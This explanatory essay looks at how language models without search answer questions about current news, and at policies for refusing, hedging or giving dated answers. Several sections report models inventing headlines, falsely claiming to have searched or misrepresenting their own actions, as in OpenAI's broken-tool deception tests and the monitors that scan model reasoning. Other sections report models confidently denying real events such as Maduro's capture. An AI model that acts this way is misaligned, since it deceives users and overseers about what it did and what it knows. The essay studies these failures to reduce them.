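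A model may also invent news because it is trying to follow the user's instructions about format. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a test that asked models about a missing chart. GPT-5.2 Thinking made up an answer 54% of the time when it could reply freely, and 88.8% of the time when the prompt demanded a strict format, such as a single whole number. OpenAI attributes this to the model putting the format ahead of abstaining. A request for "five headlines, no commentary" could have the same effect, since it leaves no room for the model to say it doesn't know today's news.

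Format requirements can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5.2 Thinking still invented more than half of its answers when it was free to explain the problem. The earlier GPT-5.1 Thinking invented an answer about 34% of the time with either kind of prompt. The two explanations are also connected, because a grader that checks only a reply's format rewards a well-formatted invention. Kalai and colleagues propose deducting marks for wrong answers, which would discourage guessing in both cases.

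### What chatbots did when asked for headlines

In the largest direct test, chatbots asked for current headlines mostly declined to give them, whereas models that simply continued the most familiar form would invent headlines nearly every time. The Reuters Institute's *‘I’m unable to’* covers two chatbots with web access, the paid Enterprise version of ChatGPT and Google's Bard, since renamed Gemini. In January and February 2024, the researchers asked each chatbot for the top five headlines from 15 news sites in each of ten countries, one site at a time. They repeated this three times, requesting 4,500 headlines in total, and recorded each site's real headlines at the same time.

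Bard returned no news 95% of the time, and ChatGPT 54% of the time. The usual reply was some version of "I'm unable to access this website". The researchers then traced ChatGPT's headlines in seven of the ten countries, where they knew the languages and the news best.

| What ChatGPT returned, with web access | Share of headline requests |
|---|---|
| No news, almost always an "I'm unable to" message | 52% |
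| A current top story from the site | 10% |
| A real story from the site, but old or not a top story | 30% |
| A real story found only on another site | 3% |
| Something too vague to match to any story | 3% |
| Fewer headlines than requested | 2% |

*Results from the Reuters Institute for seven countries. Across all ten, 8% of requests returned a top story.*

About 6% of requests produced a headline that was misattributed or too vague to match. One of the vague ones was "Politics: Articles discuss various political issues", which contains no actual news. The researchers found no case of a convincing, specific story that was untrue. The more common problem was old news presented as current. A few headlines were months or years old, and a user who had asked for news "now" had little reason to suspect it.

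Many news sites were blocking ChatGPT, so the study also gives some indication of what happens when retrieval fails. ChatGPT returned no news 86% of the time for sites that blocked it, compared with 20% for sites that did not. For the blocked sites, it gave older or less important stories in 10% of cases and vague headlines in 3%. The researchers suggest that it found some of these stories through search engines or other sites, so blocking a site did not completely cut off search.

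These results are dated, because both products have changed completely since the study. Even during its three weeks, ChatGPT's share of replies without news rose by about 15 percentage points for no known reason. Still, the results show that a chatbot asked for headlines may decline to give any far more often than it invents them. The researchers thought the companies might have chosen the "I'm unable to" replies deliberately, in which case the replies would have come from assistant training or other instructions.

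Nobody seems to have published a comparable test of recent models without search. The closest evidence comes from the dated questions of Pęzik and colleagues, where models without search differed widely in how often they abstained on events after their knowledge ended. Each of those questions was about a single event, and models may abstain or invent at different rates when asked for a list of headlines.

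Other tests without search suggest that the form of the answer greatly affects accuracy. According to a *Nature* article reposted by the website Human Progress, GPT-5 made errors in 1.4% of its claims about people and places without browsing, and in 0.8% with browsing. When it had to supply academic citations without internet access, it got 39% of them wrong. These tests were scored differently, so the gap is only a rough guide. A long description of a well-known city can draw on facts repeated many times in the training text, while a citation, like a headline, needs one exact combination of names and details in a form that is easy to imitate.

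With browsing on, GPT-5.2 Thinking made errors in under 1% of its claims about current events and news in OpenAI's December 2025 tests. This result doesn't show how the same model would behave in an app without a search tool.

### Claiming to have searched

A model can also invent a search. It might write, "I checked the national broadcaster's site this morning, and Parliament has passed the housing bill." This does more harm than an invented headline alone. Someone who knows that a model can't look up today's news may treat its headlines with caution, but few people would question a report that seems to come from a broadcaster's site.

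This happens in much the same way as with headlines, since a search and its results are also text in the conversation. The model learns from sample conversations that a question about news leads to a search, and that a search leads to an answer beginning with something like "According to". If the tool fails or there is no tool, that answer can still be the most probable continuation. The model may even write the search results itself, and they will look like real results on the topic. Grading can also encourage this, since, as Kalai and colleagues note, a test that gives no credit for "I don't know" still rewards guessing when a search finds no answer.

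In the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI acknowledged that its earlier model o3 sometimes made false claims about actions it had taken. To reduce such claims, OpenAI trained GPT-5 on tasks with deliberately broken tools and rewarded it for admitting it could not finish. OpenAI then tested the models on questions that required browsing while the browsing tool did not work, and counted a reply as deceptive if it misrepresented the model's actions or reasoning.

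| Model | OpenAI report | Deceptive replies, browsing tool broken | Deceptive replies, image missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | August 2025 | 61% | 87% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | August 2025 | 11% | 9% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | December 2025 | 9.4% | 34% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | December 2025 | 9.1% | 54% (free format), 89% (strict format) |

*Results from OpenAI. The August report does not separate free and strict formats.*

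The large drop from 61% to 11% supports the view that rewards shape this behaviour, but OpenAI changed many other things between o3 and GPT-5 that could also explain it. The right-hand column suggests that the improvement may be narrow. GPT-5.2 Thinking did slightly better than GPT-5 with a broken browser but far worse with a missing image, although both tests require the model to admit that something is missing. Training a model to admit that a search failed may therefore do little to stop it from inventing news when it has no search tool.

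These tests are meant to provoke failures, so the rates in ordinary use are lower. OpenAI checked real conversations for deception using software that scans a model's written reasoning, and found it in 7.7% of GPT-5.1 Thinking's replies and 1.6% of GPT-5.2 Thinking's. These figures include false claims about which tools the model ran and what they returned, but also invented citations and overconfident answers, so false claims of a search must be less common. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes a similar check, in which the new model rewrote the last reply in real conversations. OpenAI concluded that a very large increase in deceptive or otherwise unwanted behaviour was unlikely.

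OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a newer test that is closer to the situation of a model without search. The model gets a task that would normally require a search, but the search tool is unavailable. It fails if its final message doesn't acknowledge this. At the highest reasoning setting, the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra. In a slightly updated version of the test, GPT-5.6 Sol failed nearly 16 times as often as GPT-6 Sol. The smaller GPT-6 Luna improved less, since GPT-5.6 Luna failed nearly three times as often.

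The card's text gives these ratios without the underlying rates. Because GPT-5.6 Sol cannot have failed more than 100% of the time, GPT-6 Astra failed at most 10% of the time and GPT-6 Sol at most about 6%. The true rates may be much lower. They are not comparable with the 9% to 11% in the table, because a model can fail the newer test without claiming to have searched. For example, it might correctly name a long-serving head of government from its weights but not mention that it could not check.

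OpenAI ran the newer test without the standard instructions it adds in its own products to prevent such behaviour, so the results may be a better guide for developers who use the API than for people who use ChatGPT. Outsiders can't easily judge how demanding the test is, because the card describes it in only a few sentences. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, made a similar complaint to Fortune (2026) about the card's internal hallucination test, for which OpenAI did not give the number of questions.

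## Why do models deny events that really happened?

When a model falsely claims to have searched, its answer looks checked. A flat denial can mislead in the same way, because most people assume that a confident "no" has some basis. The best-known false denials came in the first days of 2026, from two products that could search.

### The capture of Nicolás Maduro

On 3 January 2026, US forces attacked Caracas and captured Nicolás Maduro, the Venezuelan president. Within hours, the magazine Wired asked several chatbots about it. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026), an article by the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University, quotes two of the replies. ChatGPT began its reply with "That didn't happen" and said that the United States had not invaded Venezuela. Perplexity, an AI search service, said that credible reporting did not support the question's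 premise. It added that Maduro was still president "as of late 2025" and that any sensational claims "likely originate from misinformation or hypothetical scenarios".

In *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news*, Marcus reports that ChatGPT also suggested how the user might have become confused, citing sensational headlines, false posts on social media, and people mistaking sanctions or rhetoric for military action. None of these explanations had any basis. ChatGPT probably produced them the same way a model invents a headline, since an account of the user's mistake is a likely continuation of "That didn't happen".

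According to Marcus, Claude and Google's chatbot got the news right. No model's training text could include a raid from that morning, so any chatbot that confirmed it must have used retrieval, which ChatGPT and Perplexity could also have used.

### Expected behaviour or a defect

Wired described the wrong answers as "expected behavior", since a model's knowledge ends at its cutoff. The version of ChatGPT it used had a cutoff of September 2024, fifteen months before the raid. The Tow Center disagreed. Its researchers asked ChatGPT the same question on 5 January, and this time it searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the cutoff was presumably the same and only the decision to search had changed. CJR argues that it is "a product defect" when a company advertises live search and the product doesn't use it for a simple question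 about current events.

Marcus had also tried ChatGPT, a couple of hours after reading Wired's query, and concluded that OpenAI had apparently already patched the problem. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI's staff stepped in or the software just behaved differently the second time. Perplexity told Wired that its system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and therefore used less computing power on it. If the system flagged the question at least partly because the event sounded unlikely, Perplexity was taking less care with the kind of question that most needed a search.

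Developers can test whether their products search when they should. In 2026 Anthropic ran more than 600 prompts about the US midterm elections, such as "Who are the candidates running in the 2026 US midterm elections?", to see whether they triggered a search. Anthropic could write those prompts in advance because it knew the elections were coming, but nobody outside the US government could have done the same for the raid on Caracas.

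The Tow Center's main argument does not apply to a model without search, because the model has no search tool that it could fail to use. Its maker would be at fault only for selling it as a source of current news. Wired's argument does apply, but a cutoff of September 2024 explains only why a model has no record of the raid, not why it states that there was no raid. With the same training data, it could have replied that it had no information about 2026.

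CJR's complaint about wording therefore matters even more when a model can't search. CJR considers Perplexity's answer "technically accurate" because it was dated to late 2025, but objects that the answer implied somebody had misled the user. Even "technically accurate" seems generous, because the date comes at the end, after the claim that Maduro was still president. Most readers would take the earlier statement that there had been no invasion as current.

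### What a missing memory proves

A model that denies a real event is treating the lack of a record in its training data as proof that the event didn't happen. But a missing record is evidence against an event only if the training data would have covered such an event. A rough calculation with invented numbers shows how much this matters.

Suppose a user asks whether a certain president has been captured. Before taking the question into account, the chance of such an event is 1 in 1,000, or odds of 1 to 999. People mostly ask about things they have seen reported, so suppose that someone is 200 times likelier to ask this question if the capture is real:

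odds = 1/999 × 200 ≈ 0.2

probability = 0.2 ÷ (1 + 0.2) ≈ 17%

The next step is to account for the model having no memory of the capture. If the capture would have happened after the cutoff, the model would have no memory of it whether or not it was real, so the probability stays at 17%. If it would have happened well before the cutoff, the training text would almost certainly mention it. Supposing a real capture would be missing from the model's memory only 1% of the time, the odds are divided by 100 and the probability drops to about 0.2%.

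| When the capture would have happened | Chance that a real one is missing from memory | Probability that it happened |
|---|---|---|
| Well before the cutoff | 1% | 0.2% |
| In the last months before the cutoff | 50% | 9% |
| After the cutoff | 100% | 17% |

*Illustrative figures.*

The middle row accounts for how little training data covers its final months. If the chance that the event happened is 0.2%, "That didn't happen" is a reasonable answer. If the chance is 17%, that answer would still be right about five times out of six, but the user can't tell when it is wrong.

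For ordinary news, a denial is much more likely to be wrong. If the prime minister changes once every four years, the chance that Anna Berg has left office in the eight months since the model's training text ended is about one in six, or odds of 1 to 5. Rumours of resignations are common, so suppose that people are only 20 times more likely to ask about a resignation if it really happened. The odds that Berg has left are then 4 to 1, a probability of 80%.

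A model that assumes no time has passed since its cutoff, or that disputes the date as Gemini 3 did, will use the wrong row of the table. Denying the event would be reasonable if the model's assumed date were correct.

Models make a similar mistake when they check academic citations. *HALLMARK* (2026) found that models wrongly flagged genuine papers as fake much more often when the papers were newer than the models' training data, and concluded that the models treat unfamiliar papers as suspicious. DeepSeek-V3.2 caught 98% of the invented citations, but it also flagged 76% of the genuine ones. A checker can therefore score well at spotting fakes while distrusting nearly everything it doesn't recognise. A model without search can't look up an unfamiliar paper, so it has to rely mostly on familiarity.

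*When Absence Is Evidence* (2026) describes a test in which a model receives evidence with something missing and must decide whether the absence justifies a negative answer or leaves the matter unknown. One version of the prompt explains the rule for deciding, and another omits it to show what the model does by default. Questions about news are harder because the model has to apply the rule to its own training data, which it can't look through.

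### Accepting whatever the user says

A model that accepted every claim about events after its cutoff would never deny a real one, but it would also accept the hoax about Jonas Lind's arrest. *AbstentionBench* (2025), a collection of questions that models should decline to answer, separates "false premise" questions from "stale" questions, whose answers may have changed since training. Researchers can sort questions this way because, unlike a model without search, they know what happened.

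Small models are poor at noticing false premises even when the questions don't involve recent events. In *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026), five small open models answered questions with false premises as fluently as sound ones. The researchers also asked the models directly whether each premise was sound. Qwen2.5-7B gave sound questions an average score of 0.93 and questions with false premises an average of 0.84, and Qwen2.5-3B approved nearly all of the questions with false premises.

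The models' stated judgements separated the two groups with scores of 0.43 to 0.67, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Measurements of activity inside the models did somewhat better, at 0.69 to 0.78, so the models held some information that their answers did not reflect. Models have no stored facts about events after the cutoff, so such measurements have nothing to detect. The Stanford HAI test showed that search does not always fix the problem.

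Models seem more likely to accept a false premise when they can use it. *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (2026) describes an experiment that added one unsupported statement to each of several school arithmetic problems. Some statements supplied a number, such as the price at which a character sells something, and others were useless for the calculation, such as the state where the character was born. In one example, when the added statement was useless, the model pointed out that the problem gave no financial information. When the statement gave a price, the same model calculated an answer without questioning it.

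The researchers accept that going along with a question's premise can be reasonable. People do it in ordinary conversation, and a calculation based on a stated price is correct if the price is. This is riskier with news. If someone aged 58 asks, "Now that Lind has lowered the pension age to 63, how long until I can retire?", a model that replies "five years" has confirmed a law that may not exist.

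### Answering without confirming or denying

Asked whether Berg has resigned, a model without search could reply:

> "I don't know. My information ends around April 2026, when Anna Berg was prime minister, and she may have resigned since then. If she has, her party would normally choose a new leader, and her deputy would run the government in the meantime. The government's website or a national news site will have the latest."

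This reply neither confirms nor denies the resignation, leaving open the possibility that it happened after the training data ended. The reply is still helpful because the rules for replacing a prime minister rarely change, so the model can describe them from memory. Using the word "if" makes the explanation useful when the report is true, without endorsing the report when it is false.

The same approach works for "Why did she resign?", but the model must avoid suggesting a reason. Its training data might include reports that Berg's coalition was arguing over the budget in the spring. If the reply mentions this, many users will assume the argument caused the resignation, even if the reply never says so. As for Lind's supposed arrest, the model also has less to say on the assumption that it happened. A list of crimes that could lead to a prime minister's arrest would mostly make the rumour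 sound more credible.

*DeclineCraft* (2026) tests models that answer from retrieved passages as well as their own memory. It counts a reply as a correct abstention only if the model admits that it doesn't know. A reply that denies the premise without support doesn't count, even if the denial was true when the model's sources ended. The paper recommends the wording "we could not verify that...", taken from earlier research, because a fact may be true even if the available sources don't contain it.

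Anthropic reached a similar position by revising its instructions to Claude. In September 2024, it added a line telling Claude never to call reported events after its cutoff unverified or rumours, and to simply tell the user about the cutoff. Willison (2025), in *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt*, compares such prompts to warning signs, which suggest that somebody once did what they forbid. On that reading, Claude had been dismissing real news as rumour. The next version of the prompt let Claude discuss such events as the user presented them, without confirming or denying that they happened. In July 2026, the prompt on Anthropic's French-language page *Invites système de Claude Opus 5* (2026) still told Claude not to confirm or deny claims about events after its cutoff that it couldn't check.

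The 2024 line is compatible with the wording that *DeclineCraft* recommends, "I can't verify that", which describes the model's own limits. "That is unverified" is a claim about the state of the evidence, and it would have been false on 3 January, since news organisations had already reported Maduro's capture.

### When doubt is justified

Some claims about recent events deserve more than a neutral reply because a model can refute them from general knowledge. For *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026), researchers had AI write false claims about events that a model was meant to know nothing about, then asked the model for a verdict on each claim and the basis for it. The model classified 122 of the 240 claims in the main experiment as refutable from general knowledge, such as the claim that the World Economic Forum implants microchips in people. It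 reported no reliable basis for judging another 108. It attributed its verdict mainly to a resemblance to known conspiracy theories in 9 cases and to a specific remembered fact in 1.

For about half of these claims, "I can't know, because my training data ends in May" would have been too weak an answer. A model doesn't need today's news to say that a vaccine can't contain a tracking device. The split is approximate because it relies on the model's own explanation of its reasons, and a model can easily produce reasons for a wrong verdict, as ChatGPT did when it explained the "confusion" over Maduro.

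General knowledge helps most when a claim contradicts something that does not change from month to month, like the size of a microchip, and much less when the claim is merely surprising. Journalists tend to report surprising events and people tend to ask about them, so a model that dismisses anything unusual will be wrong most often about the biggest stories. For those, it can say that the event would be remarkable and that it cannot check whether it happened.

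Hoaxes also lower the odds in the earlier calculation. It treated the question as 200 times more likely if the capture is real, on the assumption that few people ask about captures that never happened. But when a false report spreads widely, thousands of people may ask about it. If the question were only 10 times more likely when the capture is real, the probability that it happened would fall from 17% to about 1%. A model without search can't tell whether a hoax is spreading.

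Real events attract false material too. Dirga (2026), in *Maduro's capture in Venezuela unleashes flood of fake pictures and videos*, found that many of the viral images of the arrest were AI-generated. *Photos of Nicolás Maduro's capture by U.S. forces are AI-generated*, a fact-check from the European Broadcasting Union, used software that detects hidden watermarks to trace some of them to Google's AI tools. If someone had shown a model one of these pictures and asked whether Maduro's capture was real, a model that accepts everything would have accepted the fake photograph as real, while one that spotted the fake might have denied that the capture happened. The model needs to address the picture and the event separately, and it may be able to judge only the picture.

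### Correcting denials one event at a time

Developers have also dealt with false denials by writing the facts into the system prompt. Several of Anthropic's prompts stated that Donald Trump was the current US president and had taken office on 20 January 2025. The technology publisher O'Reilly noted that one of these prompts gave Claude's cutoff as October 2024, so the model could not have learned this in training.

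The line was still in the prompt for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. According to Willison, without it the model would deny that Trump was president, because of its cutoff and what it had learned about Trump's false claim to have won the 2020 election. The cutoff can't fully account for this, since the model's reliable knowledge ran to May 2025, four months after the inauguration. More probably, years of text about a false claim of victory outweighed a few months of text about a real one. Anthropic may also have simply carried the line over from older prompts.

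Anthropic's April prompt for Opus 4.7 no longer included the line. Willison attributes this to the model's later cutoff of January 2026. But Anthropic had already left the line out of the February prompt for Sonnet 4.6, whose reliable knowledge ended in August 2025, so a few more months of training text may have been enough to make it unnecessary.

Claude Opus 5's prompt includes a notice about the June 2026 suspension, which happened after the model's cutoff. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Anthropic shut the models off for everyone three days after their release, although the US government had barred it only from giving foreigners access. The prompt's general rule would have stopped Claude from denying the suspension, but also from confirming it, so the notice makes an exception for this one event, whose facts Anthropic knows.

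That exception takes about 140 words. If a developer wrote ten such notices a day for six months, the prompt would grow by roughly 250,000 words, longer than most novels, and the model would have to process all of it in every conversation. Somebody also has to choose the events and check the facts. Marcus calls these manual fixes "band-aids" and describes an endless cycle in which each new event needs another one, but doesn't show how many people do this work or how often. Developers can't add a fix for a surprise event before the first users ask about it, and the first hours are when people most want to know whether a report is true.

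Developers also have to keep these notes up to date. "Donald Trump is the current president" will one day be a stale answer supplied by the developer. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), an Indonesian-language page, shows the suspension notice still in place on 9 November, more than four months after Anthropic restored access. A newer model may still need a note. The September prompt in Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) has no such notice and gives a cutoff of the end of June. Access returned on 1 July, so that model's training data may cover the suspension but not its end.

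Most models without search never receive these notes. Anthropic's published prompts for its current models are for some chats in its own apps with web search turned off, so a tutoring app built on Claude gets neither the notice nor the general rule unless its developer writes them. Someone running Gemma 4 on a laptop would have to write their own notes, and would need to know the news already to do so.

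## Should the model refuse, hedge or answer from what it has?

No developer can write a note for every event, so a model without search needs a general policy for questions about the present. It can decline and send the user to a live source, give the latest information it has with a date, or estimate what has probably happened since. The best choice depends mainly on how quickly the fact goes out of date and how much harm a wrong answer would do.

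### Three policies

Suppose someone asks who the prime minister is. Under the most cautious policy, the model replies that it has no current information and that the government's website lists the cabinet. This reply is true whatever has happened since the cutoff, and a user with a phone can find the name in seconds. Unlike any other policy, this one doesn't require the model to judge how old its knowledge is, which some models, such as Llama-3.3-70B, do badly. But the model withholds a name that would usually have been right.

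A model can hedge by giving a dated answer, such as "Anna Berg was prime minister as of April 2026." The best argument for this is that users often know things the model doesn't. Someone who remembers a change of government in the autumn, but not the new leader's name, will see that the answer predates the change. A plain "Anna Berg" might have convinced them that their memory was wrong, and a refusal would have given them nothing to compare it with. The date should be in the same sentence as the name, because a user who copies the sentence into an email may leave out a separate disclaimer.

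The case for an estimate is that the user asked about today, not April. Training text contains a good deal about the future, such as election dates, the ends of terms and announced retirements. Suppose Berg had said in March that she would step down in October. The dated answer would still be true, but it would leave out the most useful information the model had. A better answer would be "She had announced that she would step down in October, so someone else is probably prime minister now." But the estimate has to stay that general, because a model that goes on to describe the successor's first budget is fabricating news.

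### What OpenAI and Anthropic prescribe

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public document on how the company wants its models to behave, names the knowledge cutoff as one cause of uncertainty. It ranks a confident right answer as the best outcome, followed by a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and finally a confident wrong answer.

The ranking puts abstention in the middle, so it supports neither answering everything nor declining everything. But it gives only an order, so it doesn't determine whether a model with an 83% chance of naming the right prime minister should answer. OpenAI also offers a rule of thumb that a model should express doubt whenever this would, or should, affect what the user does, and should do so more explicitly when it is less sure or the stakes are higher.

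Two of the Spec's examples involve old information. When a user asks for the population of Paraguay, a good reply comes from a web search and gives the date of the estimate. Saying the population "is currently" the 2022 census figure violates the Spec, because that figure is probably out of date. In the other, which shows no search, a baseball fan asks for a team's roster, and an acceptable reply begins "As of August 2023".

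A model can also violate the Spec by hedging too much. If a user asks why one company wants to buy another, the model should give the reported reasons and add that neither company has confirmed them. OpenAI marks a reply as a violation if it says only that the matter is hard to judge and all speculation. The Spec discourages expressing confidence as a percentage unless the user asks for one, and recommends phrases like "I think" or "if my information is up to date" instead.

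These rules on expressing uncertainty are defaults that developers and users can override, even implicitly. If an app asks for just a name in a fixed format, the Spec tells the model to supply only the name, which leaves no room for a date. A developer who wants the date can add a field for it.

The ranking comes from the October 2025 version of the Spec. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an August 2026 update clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". The notes don't mention any change to the ranking. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the Spec. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes the Spec as a "north star" and introduces a set of tests for it.

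Anthropic's instructions are more specific about news. In September 2026, Anthropic published a prompt for Claude Fable 5.1 that covers some chats in its own apps with search off. In it, Anthropic tells Claude to answer as "a highly informed individual" from June 2026 would when talking to someone today. For questions about current events or office-holders, Claude should give its latest information, note that it may be outdated and point to web search. When Claude gives a name, figure or web address that it can't verify, it should say so. If it has no real basis for one, it should say it doesn't know.

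For questions about office-holders, Anthropic prescribes that the model answer, say how old its information is, and point the user to a current source. The comparison with an informed person also allows some estimates. Someone who lost all contact with the world in June 2026 would know in December that the US midterm elections were scheduled to have taken place, but not who had won.

Claude should mention its cutoff only when relevant, but it should also warn the user wherever its knowledge could be out of date. These instructions are hard to reconcile because almost any fact could be out of date. A model that took the second instruction literally would add a warning even when naming a country's capital.

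The advice to point to web search works in Claude's apps, where users can often switch search on. A developer who copies the published text into a tutoring app without search would need to name an outside source instead. Anthropic also adds unpublished instructions when features such as web search are on, according to Claude's own account, which Willison quoted.

### When an answer is worth giving

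A simple calculation can supply the threshold that the developers' documents lack. Let a right answer be worth 1 and an abstention 0, and let a wrong answer cost *c*. If the model's answer has probability *p* of being right, then

average value of answering = *p* × 1 − (1 − *p*) × *c*

This is above zero, and answering is therefore better than abstaining, when

*p* > *c* ÷ (1 + *c*)

If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, *c* is 1 and the model should answer when it is more than 50% likely to be right. If a wrong answer does three times as much harm, *c* is 3 and the threshold rises to 75%. At *c* = 9 it is 90%. The harm depends on what the user is doing. For example, naming the wrong prime minister does much less harm in a pub quiz than in a printed school textbook.

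The next step is to estimate *p* for a fact that may have changed. If facts of a certain kind last *T* months on average and are equally likely to change in any month, the chance that one is still true after *t* months is approximately

*p* = exp(−*t*/*T*)

Nine months is a realistic value for *t*, since the earlier estimate of the average gap for Claude Opus 4.7 was eight and a half months.

| Fact | Average duration | Chance it is still true after nine months | Answer at *c* = 3? | Answer at *c* = 9? |
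|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top headline | 1 day | almost 0 | no | no |
| Bus fare | 1 year | 47% | no | no |
| Prime minister | 4 years | 83% | yes | no |
| Capital city | 200 years | 99.6% | yes | yes |

*Illustrative durations.*

Rearranging the formula gives the longest gap at which an answer is still worth giving:

*t* = *T* × ln(1 + 1/*c*)

For an office that people hold for four years on average, this is nearly 14 months for the quiz (*c* = 3) and 5 months for the textbook (*c* = 9). GPT-6 Astra is now seven months past its cutoff, so it could name a prime minister for the quiz but not for the textbook. Gemma 4 is 22 months past its cutoff and should not name one for either without a hedge.

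So far the choice has been between a plain answer and none. To include hedging, suppose that a hedged right answer is worth 0.9, because checking it takes the user some time. Suppose also that half of all readers heed the hedge, so that a hedged wrong answer costs only half of *c*. These values fit OpenAI's ranking, and they produce three bands:

| Cost of a wrong answer | Decline | Hedge | Answer plainly |
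|---|---|---|---|
| *c* = 3 | *p* below 63% | 63% to 94% | above 94% |
| *c* = 9 | *p* below 83% | 83% to 98% | above 98% |

The prime minister's name is well within the hedging range at *c* = 3 and on the border between hedging and declining at *c* = 9. The capital city needs no warning in either case, which is one way to interpret Anthropic's "only when relevant".

These numbers are more useful to a developer writing instructions or deciding how to grade answers than to a model, which doesn't run this calculation before it replies. They also leave out several things that can change the result.

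Fixed terms and scheduled elections matter most. A president one year into a fixed four-year term will very probably still be in office nine months later, while one who had two months left and could not run again will have gone. The formula gives both an 83% chance of still being in office, so a model that knows the dates should use them instead of the average. The formula also underestimates turnover in offices that change hands exactly once every four years. It gives a 37% chance of a change after 22 months, compared with the 46% calculated earlier.

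The gap *t* should also start where the model's knowledge really ends. For GPT-5.5, that was six months before the stated cutoff. If a model has the same six-month difference, then nine months after its stated cutoff, *t* is 15 months, and the chance that the prime minister is still in office drops from 83% to 73%, just below the threshold at *c* = 3. The model may also have misremembered the name, and that possibility lowers *p* further.

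Finally, the formula suits a neutral question like "Who is prime minister?" But if the user asks whether Berg has resigned, the fact that they are asking makes it much more likely that Berg has, as in the earlier calculation.

### Good replies to five kinds of question

A request for this morning's headlines is the easiest case, and the model should decline:

> "I can't look up today's news, and my information ends around April 2026. Your national broadcaster's website will have this morning's top stories. If you paste one here, I can explain the background."

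The offer at the end is worth including because much of a news story is background that predates the day's events. A model can explain how a housing bill becomes law without knowing that parliament voted on one last night. A list of April's headlines would be less helpful, even if dated, because someone skimming could easily mistake them for today's.

For an office-holder, the model can give the name and its date:

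> "Anna Berg was prime minister in April 2026, when my information ends. That may have changed, and you can check the government's website if you need to be certain."

The model should not add "as far as I know, she still is", because that suggests it has evidence that nothing has changed. Sometimes it can avoid the problem by leaving out the name. For example, a letter to the head of government can begin "Dear Prime Minister". OpenAI tells its models to leave out uncertain details that the reply does not need.

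A share price changes within minutes, so a model without search should decline to give the current one. For slower prices, a less exact answer can be much safer. In the table above, a bus fare has a 47% chance of being unchanged after nine months. But if a fare stays within 10% of its old level for five years on average, an answer with that margin has an 86% chance of being right. OpenAI's Spec similarly recommends round numbers and ranges for uncertain quantities. A good reply might be:

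> "A monthly bus pass cost 62 crowns in April 2026. Fares tend to go up about once a year, so I'd budget 60 to 70 crowns and check the operator's website before buying."

Election results don't age in the same way. Whoever won in 2023 will always have won in 2023, so the model can answer plainly. "Who won the last election?" is riskier because there may have been another election since. The model should name the year in its answer. If it knows that an election was due after its cutoff, it should mention that too:

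> "The mayoral election was due on 20 September 2026, after my information ends. I don't know who won, or whether it went ahead on that day. The electoral commission's website will have the official result."

This reply leaves out the spring opinion polls because a user could mistake "Lind was ahead by ten points" for the outcome. The polls would support an estimate, so the model can give them, with their date, if the user asks who was likely to win.

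There is some reason to keep replies about elections short. Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that Forum AI tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok, which can all search the web, and found at least one factual error in nearly 36% of their answers to questions about elections. A longer answer makes more claims that could be wrong, and a model without search cannot check any of them.

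In an emergency, a single question often mixes facts that change by the minute with advice that hardly changes at all. Someone who can smell smoke and asks whether to leave home needs the current evacuation orders, which the model does not have. Even a 99% chance of being right would be too low if a wrong answer could kill someone. But the model does know what people should generally do when a wildfire is near, and a bare refusal would waste that knowledge. The live source should come first, and the reply should be short:

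> "I can't see live warnings, so I can't tell you whether your street is safe. Check the fire service's alerts or local radio now. If officials tell you to leave, or you see fire nearby, go at once. Call 112 if you can't get out safely. If you have time, take your medicines, phone and identity papers."

The emergency number has to match the user's country, and the model should leave it out if it doesn't know where the user is. Above all, the model should not say it knows of no fire in the area, because a frightened person may then think it is safe to stay.

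Emergencies and wars also produce false reports quickly. NewsGuard (2025), a company that rates news sources and tracks false claims, tested 11 chatbots in June 2025, when many of them could already search. The false claim they repeated most often was that a Chinese military cargo plane had secretly flown into Iran during the war between Iran and Israel. A model without search can't check such a report if a user pastes it in, but it can point to official warnings and avoid repeating the report as fact.

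### Whether hedges and pointers work

The case for hedging depends on readers noticing the hedge. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a hedge that many readers would probably have missed. NPR, the US public radio network, worked with NewsGuard to test six chatbots, all with internet access. One question was whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers who received medical treatment in France had stayed there illegally. Meta AI attributed the claim to the French magazine Le Point, which had never published it; the claim came from a video impersonating the magazine. Meta AI said it had found no official confirmation, but only in the sixth paragraph and at the end.

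NPR did not count such replies as successes. A successful reply had to answer correctly or challenge the false premise at the beginning, analyse the claim accurately and reach the right conclusion. Morgan Wack, who studies digital political persuasion at the University of Zurich, told NPR that caveats like Meta AI's are better than nothing but doubted that they excuse several paragraphs of disinformation. OpenAI's Spec allows a model to put its qualifier next to the doubtful part of a reply or at the end. For old news, the first position seems much safer, because a reader who stops after "In April 2026, the prime minister was Anna Berg" has already seen the date.

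Wack's view is an expert's judgement, and NPR did not test what readers took from the replies. By the earlier figures, at *c* = 3, naming the prime minister with a hedge is better than declining even if every reader ignores the hedge, because the name is right often enough. At *c* = 9, just over half of readers would have to heed it. In the Reuters Institute's survey, a little under half of people who used chatbots for news said they often or always clicked through to the source. More people may notice a date, since that takes less effort than opening a link, but the survey didn't measure this.

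Another objection is that people stop reading warnings that appear everywhere. Suppose a model answers 80 questions about stable facts, with a 1% error rate, and 20 about office-holders, with a 17% error rate. If every answer carries a warning, a user who checks them all will find an error about once in 24 checks. If only the 20 answers about office-holders carry one, a user who checks those will find an error about once in six, and will have much more reason to keep checking.

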